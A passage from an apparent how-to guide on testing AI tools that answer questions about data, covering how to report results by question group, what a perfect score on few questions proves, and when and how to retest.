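8. Report each group separately, with the number of questions. In the invented test, Tool A's lead of six answers on 60 answerable questions could be due to chance, but Tool B's lead of 15 on 20 unanswerable ones could not. A perfect result on a small group also proves less than it seems to. If a tool makes no mistakes on *n* questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 20 questions that is 15%, and it takes about 300 questions without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%.

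9. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the structure of the data changes. Keep some of the questions away from the people who adjust the tool, so that they can't tune it to the test. Between full tests, run the checks that change the table on the questions people ask every month. If someone doubles the payments in a copy of the file and the reported sales stay the same, the tool is adding up the wrong column.
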